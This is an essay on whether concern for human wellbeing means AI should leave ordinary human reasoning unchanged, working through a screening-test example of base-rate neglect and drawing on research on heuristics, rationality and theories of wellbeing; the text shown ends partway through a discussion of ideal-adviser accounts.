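# Does caring about human wellbeing mean AI should leave human reasoning as it is?

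## The question and the argument behind it

People now ask AI assistants many questions that they once worked out alone or put to a friend, a teacher or a doctor. The answers affect what people believe and, over time, may also affect how they form beliefs. People disagree about what concern for human wellbeing implies about this second effect. One view is that AI built for people's good should leave ordinary human reasoning as it is, meaning the habits of inference and judgement that people now use without special training or tools. A rival view is that the same concern permits or even requires AI to improve those habits. The dispute extends beyond philosophy departments. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), for example, is an inquiry into "staying human in the age of AI" by a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

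Suppose a woman gets a positive result from a screening test. One in a hundred people like her has the condition. The test detects 90 percent of the people who have it and gives a false alarm for 9 percent of those who do not. She takes the 90 percent to be the chance that she is ill, and she asks an AI assistant about treatment. A better way to judge this evidence is to count people. Of 1,000 people like her, 10 have the condition, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people get a positive result and 9 of them are ill, which means her chance of being ill is about 9 percent.

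The assistant could correct only the number. Should it also teach her to count cases, so that the next time she sees a test result or a fraud alert, she asks how common the condition or fraud is before she trusts the result or alert?

Some researchers hope for this kind of help. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that future AI agents could make people more aware of their own reasoning, biases and blind spots, though this is a forecast rather than a finding. The screening example makes the answer look easier than it is, because the counting method is short, the woman can check it, and it may spare her an operation she doesn't need. The answer is less clear if she didn't ask for a lesson, if the assistant leads her to the right number by rearranging the facts without telling her why, or if the best available method is one that no human mind could follow.

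### AI's effect on reasoning, and AI's own reasoning

Whether AI should change how people reason is a separate question from whether AI should itself reason as people do. An assistant might estimate the woman's risk from several hundred variables in patient records, a calculation nobody could do in their head, then report the figure without changing her habits of reasoning. Another assistant might reason like a sensible friend, in steps she could follow, and over a year of conversations change how she weighs evidence in every part of her life. So an argument for leaving human reasoning as it is does not show that AI should reason the same way.

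The questions do overlap when a person needs to understand a machine's reasons. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, considers an algorithm that sentences a criminal defendant. He doubts that the defendant could understand the algorithm's explanation as offering intelligible reasons, because machine learning is so different from ordinary human reasoning.

### Four positions

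*Strict preservation* is the view that AI should leave human habits of reasoning unchanged. On this view, the assistant could perhaps give the woman the corrected figure, since that changes one belief and no habit, but it must not teach her to count. Awkwardly, this allows the assistant to give her conclusions, which encourages her to rely on it, but forbids the lesson that would help her rely on it less. A strict preservationist who notices this will probably want to rule out both.

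A weaker view, the *presumption for preservation*, holds that changing people's habits of reasoning needs a special justification, which can sometimes be given. An operation at stake might justify a change where mere convenience would not. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a related argument. It holds that human flourishing is an end in itself and includes developing and exercising capacities for thought, imagination, practical reasoning and judgement. It adds that intellectual communities have kept those capacities alive for millennia without AI, and that the present generation should not destroy the conditions later generations will need to exercise them. This "stewardship", as the paper calls it, stops well short of strict preservation because it protects those conditions and the "continued development" of mathematical practices, which allows the practices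 to change.

Those who hold *conditional permission* welcome new ways of reasoning if they come about in the right way, so they need to explain what the right way is. *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing* (2026) proposes that AI in education should step in "just enough" and only while necessary, with the aim that learners outgrow the help and abandon it. Another proposal is based on consent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, where users authorise a system to help bring their actions into line with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. The counting lesson is fine on the education proposal if the woman ends up able to do without the assistant, and on the consent proposal if she wanted it, so it could meet one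 condition without meeting the other.

The remaining position is a *duty to improve*, which holds that leaving a person's reasoning alone when AI could make it better is a failure of concern for that person. Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI with a physician, whose job is to promote health as well as to prevent disease or follow the patient's instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, similarly expresses the hope that AI will help people "be smarter and saner" and see more truly "by their own lights". Both texts qualify this position. Laukkonen and colleagues insist that individuals and communities decide which goals a system pursues, and Anthropic wants people to reflect in ways they would endorse.

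A duty to improve can carry conditions of that sort, but it still differs from conditional permission when nobody has asked for anything. If the assistant gives the woman only the 9 percent figure, a defender of conditional permission has no complaint, whereas a defender of the duty thinks the assistant has let her down.

### The argument in premises

The case for leaving human reasoning alone can take many forms, but the one that starts from wellbeing runs like this:

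1. Concern for people's wellbeing requires protecting what their wellbeing consists in or depends on.
2. Their wellbeing consists in, or depends on, their reasoning.
3. What matters in that reasoning is its present form.
4. So AI built out of concern for wellbeing should leave the present form of people's reasoning alone.

"Wellbeing" here means how well a person's life is going for that person, the philosophical sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. It is broader than health, and it differs from moral goodness, since a villain's good health may be good for him and still be regrettable.

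Premise 1 makes a moral claim that no theory of wellbeing supplies, even though it sounds like a truism. A theory of wellbeing is about what is good for people, and getting from there to what anyone should do about it takes a further, moral claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold that clear thinking is among the greatest goods in a life and also that nobody may interfere with another adult's muddled thinking.

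"Protecting" is also ambiguous. It can mean giving something some weight or keeping it safe no matter what else is harmed. If the woman's reading of her test leads her to have surgery she does not need, protecting her habit of judgement damages her health, which her wellbeing also depends on. Strict preservation therefore requires the stronger meaning, while a presumption in favour of preservation requires only the weaker one.

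### What wellbeing consists in, and what it depends on

Premise 2 contains the phrase "consists in, or depends on" because reasoning could matter in two ways. Something has *intrinsic* value if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is good because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The answers eventually reach something that "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that.

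The same questions apply to the screening case. It is good that the woman judges her result correctly because she will avoid an operation, and avoiding the operation is good because it spares her pain. If her reasoning is valuable only for this reason, it is a tool, and a reliable adviser would serve her just as well. But working out what her result means might itself be part of what makes her life go well, even when it changes nothing else.

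Theories of wellbeing disagree about where such chains stop. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families, a classification Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions and argues against the classification.

- Hedonist theories hold that what is good for a person is pleasure and the avoidance of pain.
- Desire theories hold that what is good for a person is getting what she wants.
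- Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and that their being so is not just a matter of pleasure or desire.

All three can give premise 2 some support, if only because bad judgement tends to reduce people's pleasure and leave their desires unmet. The stronger claim, that reasoning is itself part of a good life, needs more support. Tasioulas offers some by imagining a government that puts a happiness drug into the water supply. The citizens become happy without doing anything to achieve it, and he thinks successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits is at the core of wellbeing. A committed hedonist will be less troubled by the drug, but if Tasioulas is right, an assistant that did all of someone's thinking for her could leave her worse off even if every answer was correct.

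### Where the argument is weakest

Premises 1 and 2 imply that AI should protect people's reasoning, but protecting reasoning can mean changing it, as good schools do with children. The conclusion that AI should leave reasoning alone also requires premise 3, the claim that the valuable thing is reasoning in its present form, so most of the dispute is about that premise.

"People's reasoning" can mean the ability to reason, the activity of reasoning, a person's authority over her own conclusions, the truth of those conclusions, or the particular habits by which she now reaches them. Suppose the assistant teaches the woman to count. Her ability grows, and she does more of the thinking than when she read a percentage off a leaflet. She still makes the decision about treatment, and her estimate is closer to the truth. She loses only the habit of mistaking a test's detection rate for her own chance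 of being ill. On this argument, only someone who values present habits for their own sake has a reason to regret the lesson. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't support valuing habits that way. It includes knowledge, understanding and wisdom, but no particular way of drawing inferences.

A defender of premise 3 can fairly reply that the case is skewed, because one plain error is easy to give up. But habits of judgement depend on one another, and nobody may know in advance which can be removed without harming the rest. People may also acquire the ability through their present habits. In The Irish Times' *University students who always turn to AI to fix things* (2026), a university teacher argues that learning involves failure, such as the draft that doesn't work, and that a tool that removes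 the struggle removes the part of education that students learn from. This is one teacher's impression of seminars, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible.

According to both replies, the present form of human reasoning is valuable as a means, or as a safe bet under ignorance. The replies lose their force wherever another form would do the same job, or wherever people learn which habits they can safely change. They support a presumption in favor of keeping the present form, but strict preservation requires the stronger claim that this form is good in itself, or that no one could ever separate it from what is good in itself.

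The other three positions all disagree with premise 3. Defenders of the presumption weaken it to say that the present form of human reasoning often or probably matters. Defenders of conditional permission reject it and care instead about how a change comes about. Defenders of the duty to improve also reject it, and they strengthen premise 1 to say that concern for wellbeing requires promoting what wellbeing depends on, not just protecting it.

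Someone can reject premise 3 and still think that reasoning matters and that AI's influence on it should have limits. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, treats outside supports such as writing and numeracy as part of what human intelligence has become. On this view, there is no untouched form to preserve, so the paper argues for guiding cognitive change rather than preventing it. But it also warns of the danger of AI systems taking over evaluation and questions of value while people's roles and practices fail to adapt. Anthropic, which wants AI to improve how people think, likewise names manipulation and unhealthy dependence as ways AI could degrade human thinking.

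People who reject the premise also differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, is at the far end. As Laukkonen and colleagues summarise it, a superintelligent AI should try to work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, which makes present human thinking something to correct. Laukkonen and colleagues do not themselves assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.

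The teacher in The Irish Times doesn't think the old way of studying was sacred. When the teacher was a student in 2017, slow searching, long reading and getting stuck were by-products of the tools available, but now someone has to teach them deliberately. So the teacher sometimes begins a seminar by asking students to reconstruct the argument of the week's reading from memory, in a few sentences, before anyone opens the text.

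## What ordinary human reasoning is, and whether it stays the same

According to Premise 3, the value of people's reasoning lies in its present form, so anyone who defends the premise has to say what that form is. "Ordinary human reasoning" could mean at least four things that someone might want to protect.

A defender of ordinary human reasoning might mean average performance, the answers most people give to a problem like the woman's test result. Or the defender might mean intuition, the answer that strikes someone as right before she has worked anything out. A third possible meaning is competence, the underlying ability a person keeps even when hurry or a confusing leaflet stops her from using it. Linguists similarly say that a fluent speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. The defender might also mean the norms a person accepts on reflection, after comparing her general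 rules with her judgements about particular cases.

Most people get problems like the screening one wrong, and the woman's intuition is wrong too. But she can count, so she arguably has the ability to get it right, and if someone shows her the counting method, she will probably prefer it to her first guess. An assistant that teaches her the method therefore changes her reasoning in the first two senses but not in the last two.

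Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, describes a gap of this kind, in which people are bad at producing logical conclusions but impressively good at recognising which conclusions are justified. He hypothesises that they often start from an incomplete specification of the problem. The woman's specification leaves out the healthy people who also test positive.

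### One test result, worked two ways

The standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes's theorem. Applied to the woman's result, it divides the chance of being ill and testing positive by the chance of testing positive at all. With percentages, the calculation goes like this:

- Ill and positive: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009.
- Healthy and positive: 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891.
- Positive at all: 0.009 + 0.0891 = 0.0981.
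- Chance of illness given a positive result: 0.009 ÷ 0.0981, or about 9 percent.

If she counts people instead, she gets the same 9 percent after one addition (9 + 89) and one division (9 ÷ 98).

The answer is low because the condition is rare. If it affected one person in ten, then among 1,000 people, 90 of the 100 who were ill and 81 of the 900 who were healthy would test positive, so a positive result would mean a 53 percent chance of illness. Psychologists call the share of people who have the condition the *base rate*, and the mistake of ignoring it *base-rate neglect*.

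Doctors make this mistake too. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a study in which David Eddy gave physicians a breast-screening problem. The correct probability of cancer was 7.8 percent, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70 and 80 percent.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that the percentages were part of the trouble. They gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes's theorem. Each student saw every problem twice, a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. An answer passed only if it was right to within rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students passed 16 percent of the time with percentages and 46 percent with counts. These figures rose to 28 and 50 percent when some of the information in the problem was already combined.

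The written working also shows how students went wrong. The table applies their three main mistaken methods to the woman's test.

| Method | Calculation | Chance of illness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's theorem | 9 ÷ 98 | about 9% |
| Multiply the base rate by the detection rate | 1% × 90% | 0.9% |
| Take the detection rate as the answer | 90% | 90% |
| Subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate | 90% − 9% | 81% |

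The most common of these mistakes was multiplying the base rate by the detection rate, which would leave the woman far too calm. The mistake she made was the second most common, and it leaves her far too frightened. People read test results in several incompatible ways, at least one of which is correct, so someone who wants to preserve the ordinary way would have to choose among them.

Counts also help experts. In a later study of physicians, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46 percent reached the Bayesian answer when given counts. But the size of the benefit varies widely. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled many such experiments and found that most people got the answer wrong even with counts, though about 24 percent got it right, compared with 4 percent when given percentages.

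The counts also have to come from one group in its natural proportions. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ill people and 100 healthy people, and the test flags 90 of the ill and 9 of the healthy. Then 90 of the 99 people flagged are ill, or 91 percent, which is almost exactly the woman's original error. Because the researcher chose equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the counts no longer reflect the base rate.

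### Do such errors show that people are irrational?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman led the research programme that made these errors famous. They explained many of them by *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that often work but lead to predictable mistakes, called *biases*. One heuristic is representativeness, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes an experiment in which people read personality profiles. When a profile fitted a Republican well and a lawyer badly, people thought the person was more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, which is impossible because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

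Stich also describes Peter Wason's selection task, in which people decide which of four partly hidden cards they must check to test an if-then rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. But when the rule was about whether sealed envelopes carried the right stamp, 22 of 24 people succeeded. The setting changed performance about as much as anything in the screening experiments.

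Gerd Gigerenzer thinks results like these count against the charge that people are irrational. His view, which he calls *ecological rationality*, is that how good a method of reasoning is depends on the environment in which someone uses it. A pocket calculator gives wrong answers if its user enters numbers in the wrong notation, even though it can multiply. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 10 people with a disease, 8 of whom had a certain symptom, and 990 people without it, 95 of whom also had the symptom. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to judge how likely the disease is. Neglecting the base rate, which is how common the disease is, does her no harm because the number 95 already reflects it.

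This explains well why the woman goes wrong, but it is less of a defence than it may seem, because she has to rely on leaflets and her habit fails with them. The experiments also don't establish the evolutionary claim that human minds adapted to counts of events as people encountered them. By Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's own analysis, counts make the arithmetic simpler, and that alone might explain the improvement. The two camps also agree on the facts more than their rhetoric suggests. Navarrete and Mandel (2016) point out in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that frequencies help.

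Stich accepts that people often apply a good rule to cases it doesn't suit, but he still calls the result bad reasoning. He compares them to a toad that keeps swallowing BB pellets as they roll past. The toad's strategy generally serves toads well, but it is wrong for pellets.

On Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's account, *resource rationality*, the best of the methods a limited mind can run is the one that leaves the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the time and effort it takes. A rough guess about a positive result could be the best way to treat a spam warning but a terrible way to decide about surgery. A researcher could excuse nearly any error by assuming that thinking took enough time and effort, so the account explains something only where there is independent evidence of how much it took. The account is also awkward for anyone who wants present habits to stay as they are.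 If an assistant can lay out the counts in a second, a careful method takes little effort, and a shortcut that made sense last year may stop making sense even though the woman's mind has not changed.

The practical advice differs more than the diagnosis. Someone who blames the heuristic will want to correct it, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wanted to rewrite the problem to help people reason the Bayesian way "without even teaching them". It is a separate question whether rewriting the problem respects a person as much as teaching them does, but neither approach is meant to preserve the misreading of percentages.

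### Could ordinary intuition be the standard?

All of this assumes that Bayes's theorem is the right standard and that people fall short of it. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen challenged the assumption in 1981, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* His answer to the title's question was no. The article appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) with commentaries by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and many others. As Stich reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

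1. The evidence for any rule of good reasoning consists of people's intuitions about which particular inferences are right.
2. A theory of good reasoning turns the bulk of those intuitions into a simple, idealised set of rules.
3. A psychological theory of people's competence in reasoning idealises the same intuitions in the same way.
4. So the two theories match, and the competence of normal people is bound to be correct.

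Cohen accepted that people make mistakes when they forget, lose concentration or run out of memory. He thought these lapses were no more evidence against their competence than slips of the tongue are evidence against their knowledge of grammar.

If the argument works, it gives some support to leaving human reasoning alone. No person or AI system could have a standard of good reasoning independent of ordinary intuition, so none could use one to declare ordinary competence defective. AI could only help people live up to standards they already have.

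Stich first objects to the assumption that everyone has the same reasoning competence. French and Korean speakers have different grammatical competences. If competence in reasoning varies in a similar way, the argument leads to several theories of good reasoning without establishing which is right. Cohen could reply that each person's competence is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone. Stich rejects both replies because either could make a plainly foolish rule count as good reasoning.

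His other objection is that people can still accept foolish rules after reflection. Some philosophers, following Nelson Goodman, hold that a rule of inference is justified when people have adjusted their rules and their particular judgements until the two agree, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Stich (1988), *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, tests this view with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a dice result becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Stich thinks that many gamblers would endorse this principle after thinking about it. An 1874 logic textbook taught that the chances of throwing a face that has not come up grow "until they approach very near to certainty".

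Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had earlier proposed that the reflective equilibrium of experts should be the standard. Stich later gave that up as well, arguing that a community of experts could come to endorse a crazy set of rules.

Cohen replied that everyone with an intellectual conscience believes they could, in principle, teach anyone else the correct rules. Stich found this baffling, and in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991) he asks whether it covers people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced senility. That seems a little unfair to Cohen, whose original claim concerned normal adults. But even if Cohen's reply is true of all normal adults, a standard based on what people would accept after good teaching is no longer based on their untutored intuition, and that teaching may be exactly what a strict preservationist wants to forbid.

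Stich does concede to Cohen that experimenters can easily misjudge a person who has understood the question differently or added a premise of her own. The woman may have symptoms, for example, and so not think of herself as a typical person at a screening. The one-in-a-hundred figure would then be the wrong base rate for her, and an assistant that corrected her without asking would be mistaken.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

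Stich proposes to judge ways of reasoning by their results rather than by intuition. His 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason* asks readers to imagine a powerful Genie who offers to alter how their minds form beliefs, either to give them more justified beliefs or to give them more true ones. Stich thinks most people who saw the matter clearly would find neither offer especially tempting, because the ordinary notions of justification and truth each belong to a large family of similar notions, and people inherited these ones by historical accident. In his view, people should ask which change would bring about the things they value for their own sake, such as happiness or power over nature. A way of reasoning could therefore be better for one person than for another if their values or circumstances differ.

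Stich's view of truth is surprising. *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* (Labinaz, 2016) examines one of his examples, in which a man called Harry correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45. He catches it, it crashes, and he dies. If he had believed that it left at 8:15, he would have lived.

Labinaz replies that the false belief would have saved Harry only by luck. False beliefs about timetables have no general connection with survival, and Stich never describes his alternatives to truth clearly enough for anyone to pursue them. The reply is convincing for practical purposes. The woman wants to avoid an unnecessary operation but get treatment if she needs it, and both aims depend on an accurate estimate of her risk. True beliefs are the best available means to nearly everything people want from a medical test.

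Labinaz also asks how Stich's standard would rank two methods when the people who use them value different things. There may be no answer. Stich accepts this relativism, but an AI company that serves millions of people with different goals would find his standard hard to apply.

Someone can also reason very effectively towards a goal that isn't worth having. Boddington (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of 'rationality'*, raises this problem with definitions of intelligence as success in achieving objectives. These definitions don't cover the choice of objectives, and she notes that plenty of very clever people are foolish or destructive. Stich's standard has the same gap, because it takes what people value as given.

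Even so, his approach handles the gambler better than Cohen's does. The gambler may be content with his principle, but he repeatedly loses money he wants to keep. If the woman adopts the counting method, its merit doesn't depend on whether she found it natural at first.

On Stich's view, strict preservation has to assume that people value their culture's inherited standards of reasoning for their own sake. He allows that a person might value them this way and admits that he has no argument that would move her. But he describes this as a deep conservatism about thinking, and expects few people to share it once they see that they could have inherited other standards. His approach is risky to apply here because it leaves open who may accept the Genie's offer on someone else's behalf. The woman has a reason to adopt a better method, but that doesn't yet permit an assistant to install it in her.

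### Reasoning has already changed

The woman's leaflet uses percentages, which became a common notation only in the nineteenth century, mainly for interest and taxes, according to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. So her difficulty with them can't be an ancient feature of human thought, even if the capacities behind it are very old.

Schooling seems to have changed how people reason, as well as the notation they use. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, some of whom had just begun to attend school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that a certain place is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. Many people without schooling declined to answer because they had never been there, while people with even a little schooling usually concluded that the bears were white.

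The villagers who declined to answer may have rejected the exercise rather than failed at it. They could reason well about farming and other familiar things, and refusing to vouch for bears one has never seen is sensible in many conversations. The Soviet state was also reorganising work and village life at the time, so schooling was not the only difference between the groups. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later tried to separate literacy from schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it outside school. Literacy in that script improved some specific skills but made little general difference to reasoning, whereas schooling made people better at explaining their answers to logical puzzles.

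Scores on intelligence tests rose across much of the world in the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade in many countries. This rise is called the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. The gains were largest on tests of abstract patterns and classification. Flynn thought that people had become used to sorting the world into abstract categories. For example, a modern child asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common says that both are mammals, whereas someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The rise doesn't mean that people in 1900 were stupid. Better nutrition and familiarity with tests probably explain part of it, and scores have since fallen in some countries, including Norway.

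Differences between living cultures also suggest that human reasoning varies, though the details are more disputed. Labinaz summarises work by Nisbett and colleagues, who found that Westerners tended to detach an object from its context and explain its behaviour by rules about its category. East Asians attended more to relationships and the whole situation, and were more willing to look for a middle way between opposing claims. Critics have questioned both the findings and their interpretation. There is also evidence that people reason alike. The philosopher Nenad Miščević, whom Labinaz quotes, observes that people of very different ages and levels of education make the same mistakes on the classic reasoning problems.

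But nearly all the people in those classic experiments were Western. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in 2010 that psychologists had generalised about human beings from samples of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, whose members are often unusual by world standards. The Salzburg students' answers are good evidence of how counts affect students in Salzburg, but weaker evidence of how people ordinarily reason.

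Even the standards people use to judge beliefs may differ. Stich cites research by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo on the Yoruba of West Africa, whose word *mo* is usually translated as "know". On their account, *mo* applies only to what a person has witnessed directly, so most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would not count.

Stich thinks that all normal humans probably share some ways of reasoning and acquire others from their culture, but he calls the evidence fragmentary and hard to interpret. That seems right. The evidence shows that at least some of the habits people now think of as ordinary are products of schools, notations and tests. It doesn't show that reasoning is infinitely flexible, and Luria's findings about villagers suggest that people share an ability to learn new forms of inference quickly.

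### What could stay fixed

Anyone who argues that AI must leave human reasoning as it is needs to say which period and country they mean. There is no obvious reason to prefer the habits of 2020 to those of 1920, except that people have them now. Schools and new media would also go on changing these habits, so someone would have to interfere a great deal with people's thinking to keep them fixed.

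A strict preservationist can answer that the rule applies only to AI, so teachers, books and friends may still change how people think. That position is coherent, but it no longer rests on the value of reasoning in its present form, since it allows other influences to change that form. The objection is now to AI as the source of change, and it needs separate reasons.

Past changes in human reasoning were mostly slow, and different communities went through them at different times, so people could compare the results. A widely used assistant could change the habits of millions of people in the same direction within a few years, leaving fewer differences to compare. Past changes show that change can be good or harmless, but not that the next one will be. This is a reason to go slowly and keep changes reversible, which supports a presumption for preservation much more than a ban. The reason is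 stronger for changes that are harder to undo. A woman who has learned to read a leaflet by counting cases can return to her old way of reading if she comes to dislike the new one, but a child who has only ever asked an assistant has no earlier habit to return to.

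## What theories of wellbeing say about how a person reasons

Human reasoning has changed before and will go on changing, but its present form could still be part of what makes people's lives go well. Whether it is depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists, desire theorists and defenders of objective goods disagree about whether reasoning is good for a person in itself and, if it is, whether it has to be the kind of reasoning people do now.

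### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonists think reasoning is good for a person only because of the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents. On this view, if an assistant tells the woman with the positive test that her risk is 9 percent, she is as well off as if she had worked it out herself, or better off if she hates arithmetic. A hedonist can still want to protect thinking that people enjoy. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist of a sort, ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones because people who know both prefer the intellectual ones. But someone may enjoy a better method, once she learns it, more than she enjoyed guessing.

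For a hedonist, whether a person's reasoning reaches the truth matters to her wellbeing only if it affects how she feels. *The Elements of Well-Being* describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life trying to discover how and why a child disappeared. She dies wrongly believing she has solved the case. Her pleasures were the same as if she had been right, so a hedonist has to accept that the failure made her life no worse for her.

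Many philosophers find it hard to believe that only experiences matter to wellbeing, and for decades they relied on Robert Nozick's thought experiment to refute this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. She would plug in for life and forget having done so. Everyone else can plug in too, so she need not stay outside to help them. If only experiences matter, she should accept the offer, but most people say they would refuse.

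The argument from these refusals is that many people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation is that reality is good for them. The refusals don't prove this, since people can want things that do them no good, so critics can challenge the argument by explaining the refusals another way. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) restates an explanation he first tested in 2010, that people may refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He tested it by reversing the story, telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave.

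Two other philosophers then ran their own versions, Weijers (2013) in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* and Rowland (2017) in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.

| The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Stay in reality or plug into Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Stay in the machine or leave it for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Stay in the machine or leave it for a millionaire's life in Monaco | 50% |
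| Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine and was much happier there | 45% |
| Choose for a similar stranger who would be equally happy either way | 90% |

De Brigard wrote the prison and Monaco versions. In the prison version, people may have stayed in the machine to avoid prison rather than because they were attached to it. Weijers tested Nozick's own story on first-year students, and he invented the stranger, Boris, so that neither life would be the status quo. But nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine, so people still had to weigh reality against a great deal of pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris.

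The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which answers most of the objection. The whole table also fits Rowland's reading that many people think contact with reality is good for them but will give it up for enough pleasure. The evidence is still thin. De Brigard's prison group had 24 people, and about a third of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

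These experiments are about reality rather than reasoning, since someone in the machine could still be thinking hard. Two of Weijers's runs happen to allow a comparison that is more relevant to reasoning. In the early run, he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 chose the machine for Boris. In the later run, he told them that it only felt that way, and about 55 percent chose it. The six-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

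Status quo bias is more relevant to premise 3, the claim that what matters in people's reasoning is its present form. If people tend to prefer whichever life they already have, their reluctance to change how they think is weak evidence that their present way of thinking is good for them. Attachment to a familiar way of thinking may still be a separate reason to keep it.

### What a better-informed self would want

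On the simplest desire theory, the woman's wellbeing consists in getting what she wants. If she wants to keep judging test results as she does now, doing so is good for her. If she wants to learn to count cases, learning is good for her. If she doesn't care how she gets the answer, her way of reasoning has no value for her in itself. So the theory supports preserving some people's reasoning and changing other people's.

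Desire theories of wellbeing may not support a person's wish that other people keep thinking as they do. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit describes one such theory, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, if an avalanche kills a man's child and he never learns of it, his own life has not gone worse, even though he wanted the child to live. But if he tried to give his children a good start and the education he chose ruined their prospects, his life has gone worse because his own project has failed. Similarly, if humanity's habits of thought change, that is not worse for someone who merely hoped they would last, but it might be worse for a teacher who has spent her life passing on a way of thinking.

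Mistaken desires are a problem for the simple theory. The woman wants an operation only because she thinks she is 90 percent likely to be ill, and it's hard to believe that getting one would be good for her. Many desire theorists therefore ask what she would want if she knew more, which philosophers call a *full-information* or *ideal-adviser* account. *Facts and values* (Railton, 2003), an essay from 1986, gives one of the best-known versions. On its definition, quoted in Loeb (1995), a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had a complete and vivid grasp of his own nature and situation and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends.

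Because of the words "want himself to want", what matters is what a fully informed version of the woman would want for the actual woman. The informed version already knows whether she is ill, so she has no use for a lesson in counting herself. But the actual woman doesn't know, and she will get other test results in future, so the informed version may well want her to learn.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse and clear liquids would help, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Even without advice, if the actual Lonnie happened to drink clear liquids and felt better, he might begin to want them whenever he felt ill in that way. Railton uses this sort of learning to explain how people's desires can move towards what is good for them.

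Richard Brandt similarly counted a desire as rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with facts and logic.

Both accounts already rely on better reasoning than people now use. Railton's definition removes errors such as mistaking a test's detection rate for one's own chance of being ill. So someone who accepts his account cannot treat ordinary habits of judgement as the authority on what is good for people. But they need not think that AI should make people reason like their ideal advisers. The adviser, a fully informed version of a person, is a standard for working out what is good for the person as she actually is, and might want her to keep many of her present habits. For example, the adviser would know if constant calculation would make her miserable.

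### Problems with the ideal adviser

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. The fully informed adviser has to compare the lives a person could lead, so she needs to know what each is like from the inside. Some lives depend on ignorance. A man who grows up in a closed religious community may be content partly because he has never known anything else, and an adviser who knows all the alternatives cannot experience his life with the same ignorance. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories at once, nobody has reason to trust her verdict, since no human has ever been in that condition.

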